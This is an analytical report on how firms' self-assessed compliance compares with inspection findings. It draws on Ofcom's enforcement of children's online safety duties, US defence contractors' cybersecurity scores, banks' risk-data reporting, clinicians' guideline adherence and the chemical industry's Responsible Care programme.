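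Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% had used a search engine immediately beforehand at least once. In May 2026, Ofcom imitated a logged-out user searching Google for general pornography terms and found that a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Search engines do not have the same duty as pornography services to use age checks, but they must minimise children's exposure to pornography.

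Traffic data for users generally are consistent with some moving to services without age checks. Ofcom examined 58 pornography services and found that estimated daily visitors fell sharply at those that had introduced age checks in July 2025. Ten of the 17 services that had never had age checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. But total visits to the 17 stayed broadly stable, so the visitors lost by the other services had not all moved to these. Some may have gone to sites outside the sample, used a virtual private network that hid their location, or watched less pornography.

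Ofcom concludes that age checks are effective on individual services that follow its guidance, but not yet across the sector. The tracking data support the conclusion about the sector more firmly than the one about individual services. They show many short visits to sites with age checks, as a working check would produce, but they could not show whether a child who stayed longer had got past the check or was looking at images visible without passing it.

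### Exposure to harmful content

Ofcom also asked children what they had seen. In March and April 2025, before the children's safety duties took effect, 70% of 11-to-17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content online in the previous four weeks. In November and December, about four months after the duties began, 73% did.

The increase is too small to mean much. About 1,400 children answered these questions in the first round and 1,600 in the second. Even if both had been random samples, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3 percentage points, as large as the increase. Ofcom treats the results as showing little change.

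Ofcom warns that its evidence does not establish causation. The two surveys cannot show what children would have seen in late 2025 without the duties, and exposure might have risen further. They also cannot separate the effect of age checks from other influences on what a child sees. A service might correctly identify a 13-year-old and still show her a violent video because its moderators missed it or its recommendation system promoted it. She might also have seen it before an age inference model had estimated her age.

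The survey's definition of harmful content included pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but also bullying, hateful and violent content, for which the Act does not itself require age checks. A child who had seen one bullying post therefore counted towards the 73%, even if every age check had worked.

Some other answers were more encouraging. The share of children who had seen something inappropriate that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. In another survey, 16% of children with social media profiles said they were now seeing less upsetting or inappropriate material. Children might not notice some protections, particularly where a service infers their age without telling them.

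The 73% figure is most useful as a check on the sector's overall self-assessment. In Ofcom's business survey a few months later, 59% of services said they had fully or mostly implemented the Act's requirements, and 94% had content moderation, but children's recalled exposure had hardly changed. Both findings could be accurate, because most of the surveyed businesses were probably not the social media platforms where children spend their time, and a measure can be in place without reducing harm. Ofcom concluded that the measures on social media were "not yet delivering the intended outcome".

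### Enforcement and supervision

Ofcom has treated pornography sites more severely than large social media platforms. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services. Of those services, 73% had introduced age checks or blocked UK users. Ofcom had also fined seven providers between £50,000 and £1.35 million each.

This 73% (unrelated to the 73% for children's exposure) is better evidence of how services respond to an investigation than of compliance in general. Ofcom chose its targets by risk of harm, and prioritised sites that were gaining users because they had no age checks. Some of them might have added checks anyway, as many sites did that year. Ofcom also does not say how many of the new checks it had tested and found highly effective.

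AVS Group, which ran 18 adult websites, had introduced what it called age verification, but Ofcom decided that the checks were not highly effective. In December 2025 it fined the company £1 million, plus £50,000 for not answering an information request. AVS had overstated its compliance only if it had claimed that its checks met the legal standard.

Ofcom has mostly preferred to give large platforms feedback on their risk assessments, ask for improvements and take enforcement action if the platforms do not make them. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns against suicide and self-harm content online, argues that this is too lenient. Its *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) accuses platforms of systematically understating their risks. It notes that none of 34 children's assessments gave a high risk rating for content about suicide, self-harm, depression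 or eating disorders, and that only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high rating for suicide offences. One major platform rated itself as low risk for every harm it analysed. (The Foundation's totals differ slightly from Ofcom's 32 children's assessments and 72 illegal content assessments.)

The Foundation compares these ratings with its own research, which found that more than 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful suicide, self-harm or depression content. Separate research found that more than a third of teenagers had encountered such content or eating disorder content on six large platforms in the previous week. The 95% figure describes what the platforms can recommend to one account, and a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched. The second figure is better evidence about ordinary teenagers. Both figures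 make it hard to believe that no large social media platform deserved a high rating, although a low rating may have been reasonable for some of the smaller services in the sample.

The Foundation goes further and argues that Ofcom, by asking only five platforms to reconsider their ratings, tacitly endorsed the rest. This seems too strong, because Ofcom had said it still had concerns about whether several providers' assessments were adequate, and it might have lacked the evidence to dispute a rating it did not believe. The Foundation also describes those concerns as clear-cut breaches, but a regulator's concern is not yet a finding that a company has broken the law.

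All 11 providers that Ofcom told to do more work responded. According to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), Snapchat materially improved its illegal content risk assessment, so it must now put in place a broad range of safety measures to match the risks it identified. The dating services began fixing their age checks after Ofcom contacted them. Ofcom can give this kind of feedback to many companies at once, and they can act on it without waiting for an investigation to end.

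But the Snapchat case partly supports the Foundation, because Ofcom attributes the improvement to its enforcement team's action. And until someone checks the new measures, the revised assessment shows only that the company now describes its risks more fully.

The second round of assessments lets Ofcom see whether feedback has changed the ratings. On 1 April 2026, Ofcom sent legally binding notices to 30 providers covering 43 services, requesting more than 70 risk assessments by 31 July. The most widely used social media and search services must also publish summaries of their assessments, which Ofcom expected by October 2026. The summaries should let outsiders compare a platform's rating of its own risks with independent research on what children see there.

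## How large is the gap when the same firm is self-assessed and then inspected?

Ofcom's survey and its checks covered different online services. Officials and researchers have come closer to comparing what the same people or organisations claimed with what checks found. They have done so for clinicians, US defence contractors and the world's largest banks, although none of the comparisons is perfect.

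### How a defence contractor scores itself

The 110 cybersecurity requirements for defence contractors come from Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They range from technical controls, such as encrypting data, to routine precautions, such as escorting visitors. The Department of Defense (DoD) has its own inspectors at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). According to a DIBCAC timeline (2020), contractors had to comply by 31 December 2017, but the department did not release a standard method for scoring their progress until November 2019.

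Under the department's method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not implemented. The weights in the version that DoD (2020) issued depend on how much harm a missing control could do:

- 42 requirements cost five points each. Their absence could let an intruder exploit the network or steal sensitive information.
- 14 requirements cost three points each.
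- 51 requirements cost one point each.
- Two requirements, on multifactor authentication and encryption, cost three or five points depending on how much the contractor has in place.
- The last requirement, a written system security plan, has no points value. Without the plan, an assessor cannot complete an assessment at all.

A contractor that has a plan but nothing else therefore scores

110 − (44 × 5) − (14 × 3) − (51 × 1) = −203.

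The method gives no credit for partial work, except on the two requirements with variable weights. A control that the contractor expects to finish next month counts as missing.

The department attaches a confidence level to each score. A self-assessment gets "Low" confidence "because it is a self-generated score". For a "Medium" assessment, government staff review the contractor's security plan and ask about anything unclear. For a "High" assessment, they also check that the controls in the plan exist and work. DoD's *NIST Requirement Notice* normally requires a new assessment every three years, so a score can also be out of date.

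The points mean the same thing at every confidence level, so comparing scores is a promising way to measure the gap. The department records each assessment's score, date, scope and confidence level in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), according to SPRS's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)*. An official with access to the database should be able to find contractors with both a self-assessed score and a later government score, and subtract one from the other.

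### From a claimed 110 to a verified 101

NIST's companion guide, Special Publication 800-171A, lets assessors examine documents, settings and logs; interview the people who do the work; and test a control by operating it and comparing the result with what should happen. The guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller statements, and a contractor meets a requirement only if every statement under it is true. The requirement to lock unattended screens, for example, has three statements. The firm must have chosen a period of inactivity, the screen must lock after that period, and the lock must hide whatever was on the display.

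In an invented example, a small manufacturer of aircraft parts sincerely gives itself a score of 110. An assessor finds nothing wrong with its policies, but the IT manager mentions in an interview that the vulnerability scanner stopped running in spring, when its licence expired. The assessor then logs on to the network from an office computer with only a password, because the firm had set up a second login step only for administrators and people working remotely. Finally, the assessor leaves a workshop computer alone for half an hour, and it never locks.

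| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for vulnerabilities | No scans since spring | 5 |
| Use multifactor authentication | Missing for ordinary office staff | 3 |
| Lock unattended screens | Workshop computer stays unlocked | 1 |

The verified score is 110 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 101. If the firm had not set up multifactor authentication for anyone, the score would be 99.

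Whether this nine-point gap is large depends on the measure. It is less than 3% of the 313-point range, but the manufacturer claimed to meet every requirement and did not, so it counts towards the overstatement rate just as much as a firm with a true score of −50.

The shortfall would also stop the manufacturer from getting even a temporary certificate under the department's certification programme, CMMC. At the middle level, a contractor with at least 88 points can get 180 days to fix its failures, but generally only if each failed requirement is worth one point. The manufacturer would have to restart its scans and extend multifactor authentication before it could qualify. A contractor with 22 one-point failures would score 88 and could qualify, if none of them was among the few requirements that firms may never postpone.

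None of the three failures would necessarily appear in a review of the security plan, which limits what the department can learn from its simpler checks. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* describes DIBCAC's intention to survey contractors using Medium assessments, starting with a request for each firm's security plan. Such a survey could catch a contractor whose security plan contradicted its score, but probably not one whose scanner had stopped working.

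### What official checks have found

GAO cites a 2019 report in which the Defense Department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting sensitive information. The finding shows that many controls were missing more than a year after the deadline, but not how many contractors had claimed to have them. The department created CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program, in response to the report.

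A later Inspector General report comes closer to comparing firms' claims with outside checks. It drew on five Justice Department investigations into whether contractors had accurately certified their own cybersecurity. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*, the investigators found that none of the five had. The Inspector General listed eight common weaknesses, including weak passwords, unmonitored access and a failure to scan for malware. The contractor with the fewest had four, and two contractors had seven.

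The Justice Department chose these contractors because it suspected them, so their overstatement rate of five out of five is not representative of contractors in general. The pornography providers that Ofcom decided to investigate were similarly unrepresentative. The eight weaknesses were also the common ones, so a contractor with four of them had not necessarily failed half of the 110 requirements. Nor does the number of weaknesses determine a contractor's score, because the scoring deducts one point for weak passwords but five for failing to track security incidents.

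The five cases show that a contractor can certify its compliance while lacking basic protections, but they don't show what share of contractors do so.

### Contractors' doubts about their own scores

CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services to defence contractors, commissions an annual survey of contractors about their scores. Merrill Research questioned 302 contractors for it in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). The results are self-reported, and CyberSheath stands to gain business if contractors believe they need help.

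| Year | Average self-assessed score | Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

MeriTalk (2026) reports that only 67% of the 302 contractors had submitted a score, and that 65% of those felt confident in it, which is about 130 contractors.

A score of 51 means a loss of 59 points, about the same as failing 12 five-point requirements. The average contractor with a score was therefore admitting to serious shortfalls more than eight years after the deadline. In the four-cell table at the start of this report, many of these contractors belong under admitted shortfalls rather than overstatements. Only 63% reported using multifactor authentication, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

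The 18-point rise since 2025 could reflect real improvements, a different mix of respondents or more generous scoring. Nobody checked the scores, so the survey data can't show which explanation is right. The drop in confidence doesn't resolve this either, because a contractor can doubt a correct score. Confidence may have dropped because contractors looked harder at their evidence as they prepared for outside assessments.

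In the survey, 63% of contractors that had already had a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt, which implies that 37% did not. Contractors presumably don't pay for an assessment unless they expect to pass, so 37% is roughly the share that had overrated themselves.

The 37% figure is only rough. The contractors reported their own results, and a company might prefer not to mention a failure. The number of assessed contractors was probably also small, because most contractors did not yet need an assessment and only 1% of respondents called themselves completely ready for certification. Almost all of the assessed contractors (97%) had hired outside help to prepare. If a consultant finds an expired scanner licence before the assessor arrives, the contractor's overstatement does not show up in the results. The 37% may therefore be lower than the share of contractors that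 would fail a surprise inspection.

### Checks on the private assessors

CMMC's second phase would have required many more contractors to hire an outside assessor, and the value of those assessments would have depended on the assessors' competence. A private organisation, the Cyber AB, authorises the assessment companies under a contract with the department. To be authorised, a company has to meet 12 requirements, such as passing a background check, buying insurance and having qualified staff.

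The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how 11 companies had obtained their authorisation. Officials had made sure that all 11 met 10 of the 12 requirements, but there were failures on the other two:

- The Cyber AB authorised two companies without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct for them.
- It authorised four companies without verifying that the person leading their quality control was certified.
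- It did not adequately verify for any of the 11 that both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead were on the assessment team.

The Inspector General blamed the department's lack of a quality assurance process. Five of its ten recommendations were unresolved when it published the audit because the department had not agreed to them or had not fully addressed them.

The audit did not find that any of the 11 companies had wrongly passed a contractor, and all of them may have employed certified people. DIBCAC's inspectors had generally confirmed that the companies' own systems met the cybersecurity requirements, but the department lacked good evidence that the companies were qualified. Ofcom's reviewers faced the same distinction between missing evidence and a proven failure when a risk assessment did not name anyone as responsible.

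The audit also did not test whether assessors were lenient with the contractors paying them, a risk that researchers have studied in experiments on auditors in other industries. DIBCAC could test for this by reassessing a random sample of contractors that private assessors had passed.

### The suspension of third-party assessments

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, suspended CMMC's second phase four months before it was due to begin. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), kept the existing self-assessment requirements and began a review of the programme. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the suspension also halted the third and fourth phases, and the review was to last 60 days.

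The department objected mainly to the cost. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a memorandum in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification would cost a small firm $593,800 with a third-party assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment.

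If the two estimates cover similar firms, almost two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. Much of that remainder presumably comes from putting the controls in place and documenting them, which contractors have had to do for years. Responses to the department's request for comments support this. *CMMC Pause*, by the cybersecurity company Hive Systems, draws on Federal News Network reporting and describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of assessors.

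Another practical objection was that the programme might also have too few assessors. By late 2025 it had only 92 approved assessment companies and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. GAO had found that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage.

On 3 September the department made the pause binding on its contracting officers, who had to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and open solicitations. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that Davies defended the change six days later by saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She described an assessment as a check at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of relying on a certificate for three years, but it applies at least as strongly to a self-assessment, which is also a snapshot and which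 nobody outside the firm has checked.

The review did not produce a quick decision about outside assessments. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term options. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, better labelling of sensitive information, credit for work done under other cybersecurity standards, and possibly a narrower version of the second phase. The department had not approved any of them.

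The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. He said the task force had concluded that clearer labelling could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. If he is right, the department could check a higher proportion of the companies that hold sensitive information.

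For now, the department has given up a large source of evidence about self-assessment, because the second phase would have given many contractors both a self-assessed score and an outside assessor's result for the same systems. Without it, the department will learn about overstatements mostly from DIBCAC's own inspections, contractors that volunteer for certification, and lawsuits such as the one whose settlement is reported in Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

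### Banks' data on their own risks

During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed, because the information was spread across departments and computer systems. In response, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually called BCBS 239. Its eleven principles for banks cover governance and computer systems, the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of the data, and the reports that managers receive.

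The Committee gave the first group of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy, until January 2016 to comply. It tracked their progress in a series of reports, which first used the banks' ratings of themselves and later used supervisors' ratings.

For the first progress report, in December 2013, 30 banks rated themselves against 87 detailed requirements on a scale from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully compliant). Nearly half reported material shortcomings in their data systems, the accuracy of their data or their ability to answer unusual requests, and ten expected to miss the deadline.

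However, some of the ratings were hard to reconcile. Banks tended to rate their risk reports higher than the data that went into them, and the Committee questioned how reliable the reports could be if the underlying data were poor. A regulator can compare a firm's ratings in this way without visiting it. The comparison doesn't show which rating is wrong, but it helps the regulator decide which claims to inspect.

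By the Committee's January 2015 report, the number of banks expecting to miss the deadline had risen to 14 of 31, while the other 17 did not expect to miss it. The Committee's March 2017 report gave supervisors' ratings of 30 banks for the period after the deadline, and only one was rated fully compliant.

Of the banks in the earlier group, 17 (55%) had not expected to miss the deadline, but only about 3% of the later group fully complied, a difference of roughly 50 percentage points. If the later group was the same except for one missing bank, at least 15 of those 17 had not fully complied, since the compliant bank and the missing bank could both have been among them.

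Only part of that difference is an implementation gap. The banks had made a forecast more than a year ahead, which could turn out wrong even if they understood their current systems perfectly. The UK firms that told Ipsos they would be ready for the Consumer Duty were also making a forecast. The supervisors may also have applied the principles more strictly than the banks did, because a requirement for "accurate and reliable" data leaves room for judgement. A bank with minor problems on one of the 11 principles would fall short of full compliance, so the supervisors' result does not mean that 29 banks had poor data.

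Lateness alone does not seem to explain the result. In November 2023, almost eight years after the original deadline, the Committee reported that only two of 31 banks fully complied with every principle, and that no principle had full compliance from all of them. Banks that had underestimated the work by only a year or two should have finished by then. It seems more likely that many had underestimated how far they were from the standard, or that supervisors' expectations had risen as technology improved.

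### Clinicians' adherence to guidelines

Medical researchers have a longer record of comparing what people say they do with other evidence of what they do. For example, a clinical guideline might recommend that doctors test the eyes of every patient with diabetes once a year. Researchers can ask doctors how often they do this, then check their answers against patient records, insurance claims or observed consultations.

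Adams, Soumerai, Lomas and Ross-Degnan (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, reviewed ten studies that had used both self-reports and a more objective measure. Self-reported adherence was higher in 87% of the 37 comparisons, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points. With a gap of that size, doctors who said they followed a recommendation for 80% of their patients would score 53% on the more objective measure.

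This is a net gap between average rates, so it could reflect a few clinicians who exaggerated greatly or many who exaggerated a little. In most research of this kind, clinicians faced no inspection or penalty, so the figure may not apply to companies reporting to a regulator.

The objective measure can be wrong too. A doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking may not write it down, and a researcher relying on the patient's record would then count the advice as missing. So some of the 27-point gap could come from incomplete records rather than care that was not given. Ofcom had the same problem with services that worked with outside experts but did not mention them in their risk assessments.

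In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles, Francis and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies that compared an indirect measure, such as self-report or medical records, with direct evidence of what happened in the consultation. This evidence came from observers, audio or video recordings, or actors trained to pose as patients. They found 15 suitable reports, of which only four had used appropriate statistical methods.

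The accuracy of medical records varied widely from one clinical action to another, and the evidence about self-reports was inconclusive. This weakens the case for treating 27 points as a precise estimate, but it doesn't show that clinicians' self-reports are accurate, because a few poorly analysed studies could easily miss a consistent bias.

Inflated self-assessments can still be useful to a regulator if they rank people correctly. If every clinician overstated adherence by exactly 27 points, an inspector could subtract 27 from each claim, or visit those who gave the lowest figures. *Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence* (Davis, Mazmanian, Fordis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the two had little or no relationship, or an inverse one. The other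 seven found a positive relationship. These studies concerned competence rather than adherence to particular guidelines, and rating one's own skill is probably harder than remembering whether one ordered a test. Still, they suggest that subtracting a standard amount from every claim would not make the claims reliable.

### Comparing the sectors

The gaps from these sectors should not be averaged, because they measure different things. The clinicians' figure is a difference between two rates, the contractors' 37% is the share of firms that failed, and the banks' figure compares a forecast with a later result. The review of clinicians provides the strongest evidence that self-reports are usually too favourable, because it found this in most of 37 comparisons across ten studies. The defence and banking evidence is closer to a regulated company's situation, but is less useful for estimating how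 often an ordinary firm's statement about its present compliance is false.

The table includes two British comparisons from earlier in the report, in which the claims and checks came from different groups of firms.

| Sector | Claim | Check | Apparent gap | How comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors under investigation | Certified their own cybersecurity | Federal investigations of five contractors | All five certifications inaccurate | Same firms, but chosen on suspicion |
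| US defence contractors seeking certification | Presumably expected to pass | Third-party assessment | 37% did not pass at the first attempt | Same firms, but they reported their own results after extensive preparation |
| Large international banks | 17 of 31 did not expect to miss the 2016 deadline | Supervisors' ratings of 30 banks | One bank fully complied | Nearly the same banks, but a forecast against a later result |
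| Clinicians | Reported how often they followed guidelines | Records, claims data or observation | Median overestimate of 27 percentage points | Both measures within each study, but records may omit care |
| UK payments firms | 58% expected to meet all of the Consumer Duty, and another 28% most of it | Regulator's review of 23 firms | Just over half satisfactory | Different samples, more than a year apart |
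| UK online services | 72% reported a named person responsible for risk assessments | Ofcom's review of 104 records | 34% of records named someone | Different firms, units, dates and questions |

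## Why do self-assessments differ from inspection findings, and when are they accurate?

An inspector who finds that a reported control is missing usually doesn't know why the firm's claim was wrong. The compliance manager may have misread the rule, trusted a mistaken colleague, or lied. The cause matters because clearer guidance can help a firm that misread its duty but won't stop one that is lying. Each cause should also produce a somewhat different pattern of errors, although a single failed inspection is often consistent with several causes.

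### Honest mistakes

A firm that misreads its duty can describe its systems accurately and still be wrong about whether it complies. In the ICO's survey about the Children's code, around half of businesses wrongly thought that the code covered offline companies. Misreadings like this should lead firms that otherwise have little in common to get the same few requirements wrong. The firm and the inspector would also agree about the facts. For example, if a site owner reports that visitors tick a box to confirm their age, and the inspector finds a tick-box, they disagree only about whether it meets the legal requirement.

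In other firms, the person answering does not know the system. A large company might give the form to a lawyer, who has to rely on what engineers and suppliers say. Ofcom warned that some employees in its business survey may have guessed about work outside their own jobs. Guesses should overstate what a firm does in some cases and understate it in others. A second employee at the same company might well give different answers.

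Another mistake is to count a written policy as a working control. The policy is easier to find than proof that anyone follows it, so an employee who is short of time finds the document and answers yes. Many of the risk assessments that Ofcom reviewed listed moderation policies without explaining whether they worked. A firm that makes this mistake would do well in a review of its documents but badly when an inspector tests its systems.

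A firm may also assess too narrow a part of its business. Suppose a manufacturer checks only its head office, where the IT department works, and gives itself full marks. An inspector would confirm the controls at head office but might find failures at the factories. Even a conscientious firm can find it difficult to decide what to include, because employees email sensitive drawings to each other and carry them home on laptops.

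### Wishful answers and lies

People can exaggerate without lying. A manager asked whether the company has "mostly" implemented a law may choose the meaning of "mostly" that makes the company look better. Unlike guesses, these errors should tend to favor the company, and they should be larger on vague questions than on requests for a number or a document. The FCA's survey on the Consumer Duty is consistent with this, because fewer firms claimed to have put someone in charge when they could answer "in progress" instead. Research on clinicians suggests that people also exaggerate without fear of punishment, since clinicians overestimated how often they followed guidelines even though most of the studies involved no penalty for admitting that they didn't.

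A false claim is a lie only if the person making it knew it was untrue, which the claim alone can't prove. Better evidence would be an internal audit or an email in which staff pointed out the problem before the firm submitted its answer. Inspectors who test computers or websites don't normally read such records, so the comparisons in the previous section can't show how many overstatements were lies.

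The causes can also combine. A manager who wants good news may avoid asking the one engineer likely to give bad news, and then sincerely report no known problems.

### Understatements and inspectors' errors

Some of these mistakes, such as believing that a duty is stricter than it is, make firms understate their compliance. A firm that fears a lawsuit might also understate its compliance, because it is much more likely to be sued for claiming too much than for claiming too little.

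Regulators probably miss many cases where a firm underrates its own compliance. They usually investigate because they suspect a violation, and they have little reason to inspect a firm that admits it is failing just to find out whether it is doing better than it thinks.

Inspectors make mistakes too. An inspector may visit on the one day when a system is down, or treat a missing record as a missing control. The inspector may also apply a stricter standard than the firm did, as supervisors may have done with the large banks. Even a fairly small error rate can distort the results when most firms are telling the truth. Suppose 100 firms claim to comply and 90 of them do. An inspector catches eight of the ten false claims but also wrongly fails 10% of the compliant firms:

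| | Firms | Inspector fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 90 | 9 |
| Claim is false | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 17 |

The inspector would report an overstatement rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the firms the inspector failed would have told the truth. If only 50 firms were compliant, the same inspector would fail 45 firms, five of them by mistake. Regulators should therefore worry most about inspectors' errors in sectors where compliance is already good. These errors would show up when two inspectors reached different results at the same firm, or when one inspector failed far more firms than colleagues with similar caseloads.

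### Decoupling

One sociological explanation for these differences does not depend on any individual employee's mistake or dishonesty. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them, and that having them brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. To keep that legitimacy, organisations loosen their internal coordination and control, and the formal structures become separate from daily work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

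After a new safety law, for example, a company might appoint a head of online safety and name her in its risk assessment, but give her no power to delay a product. If a regulator asked only about the formal structure, the company could truthfully answer that it had a named person. Under the theory, implementation gaps should be largest where outsiders reward a structure they can see but cannot observe the practice behind it.

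A weakness of the theory is that a policy can also go unfollowed because the firm lacks money or skill, or because nobody noticed. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through*, examined this through 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local parts of a company responded without central coordination, the decoupling could be deliberate or unplanned. Seventeen companies are too few to estimate how common each kind is, but the finding makes it risky to infer bad faith solely from a gap between policy and practice.

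Bromley and Powell (2012) reconsidered the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They distinguished between two problems:

- Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation does not carry out its policy. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, describe this as the "classic" notion.
- Means–ends decoupling occurs when an organisation does carry out its policy but the policy does little for its intended goal.

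The implementation gap measures policy–practice decoupling, which occurs when a firm doesn't carry out its stated policies. A pornography site with a faultless age check has no such gap, even if the children it turns away go to other sites. That would be means–ends decoupling, in which a firm carries out a policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. The Pentagon's chief information officer was complaining about this when she said that compliance doesn't equal security. Outside assessors mainly address policy–practice decoupling.

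A regulator can make compliance easier to check by writing detailed rules that are the same for every firm. But some firms will then have to follow a rule that protects people less well than another approach they could have taken.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-assessment for years with very little outside checking. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. CMA members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

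Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the CMA the results, signed by the chief executive. The signed results resembled an attestation, except that they went to a trade association rather than a public authority. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the CMA did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for falling short. A CMA board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

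The codes specified activities rather than results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies, using emissions reports that factories had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

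King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because members tended to be larger than non-members, King and Lenox also estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A factory's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company counted as improving if the average score of its factories fell.

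Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The evidence that they improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they did not improve faster, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

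The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew public attention to companies outside the programme.

The companies reported their own emissions, so one that measures its pollution carefully may look dirtier than one that doesn't. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have measured more carefully, but their method controls for fixed differences between companies, which should remove this bias if it stayed constant. Their models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and emissions are only one of the subjects the codes covered.

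King and Lenox did not compare any company's signed self-assessment with an inspection, so their study does not show how often companies overstated their practices. Members could have truthfully reported carrying out every practice while their emissions fell no faster than non-members'. The results therefore fit either kind of decoupling. They are still a good reason not to treat a sector's reported progress on management practices as evidence that it is causing less harm.

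King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, who competed less, and it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

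The chemical industry later changed Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The changes address the weakness King and Lenox identified, but the decision to verify members' work does not prove that their emissions fell faster.

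### When firms report their own violations

A firm that reports its own violations is also assessing itself, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate than a firm that claims to comply. The EPA's Audit Policy encourages such reports by reducing penalties for firms that audit themselves and disclose the violations they find.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether voluntary reports of violations could help regulators identify firms that police themselves effectively. Regulators were already using the reports this way and moving enforcement resources away from firms that reported. Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement seemed justified.

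The result for environmental performance matters because a regulator that inspects a factory less often will probably find fewer violations there, even if nothing has changed. In a 2008 version of the research, Toffel and Short measured abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. These declined on average at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but there was strong evidence of a decline only at those with clean compliance records.

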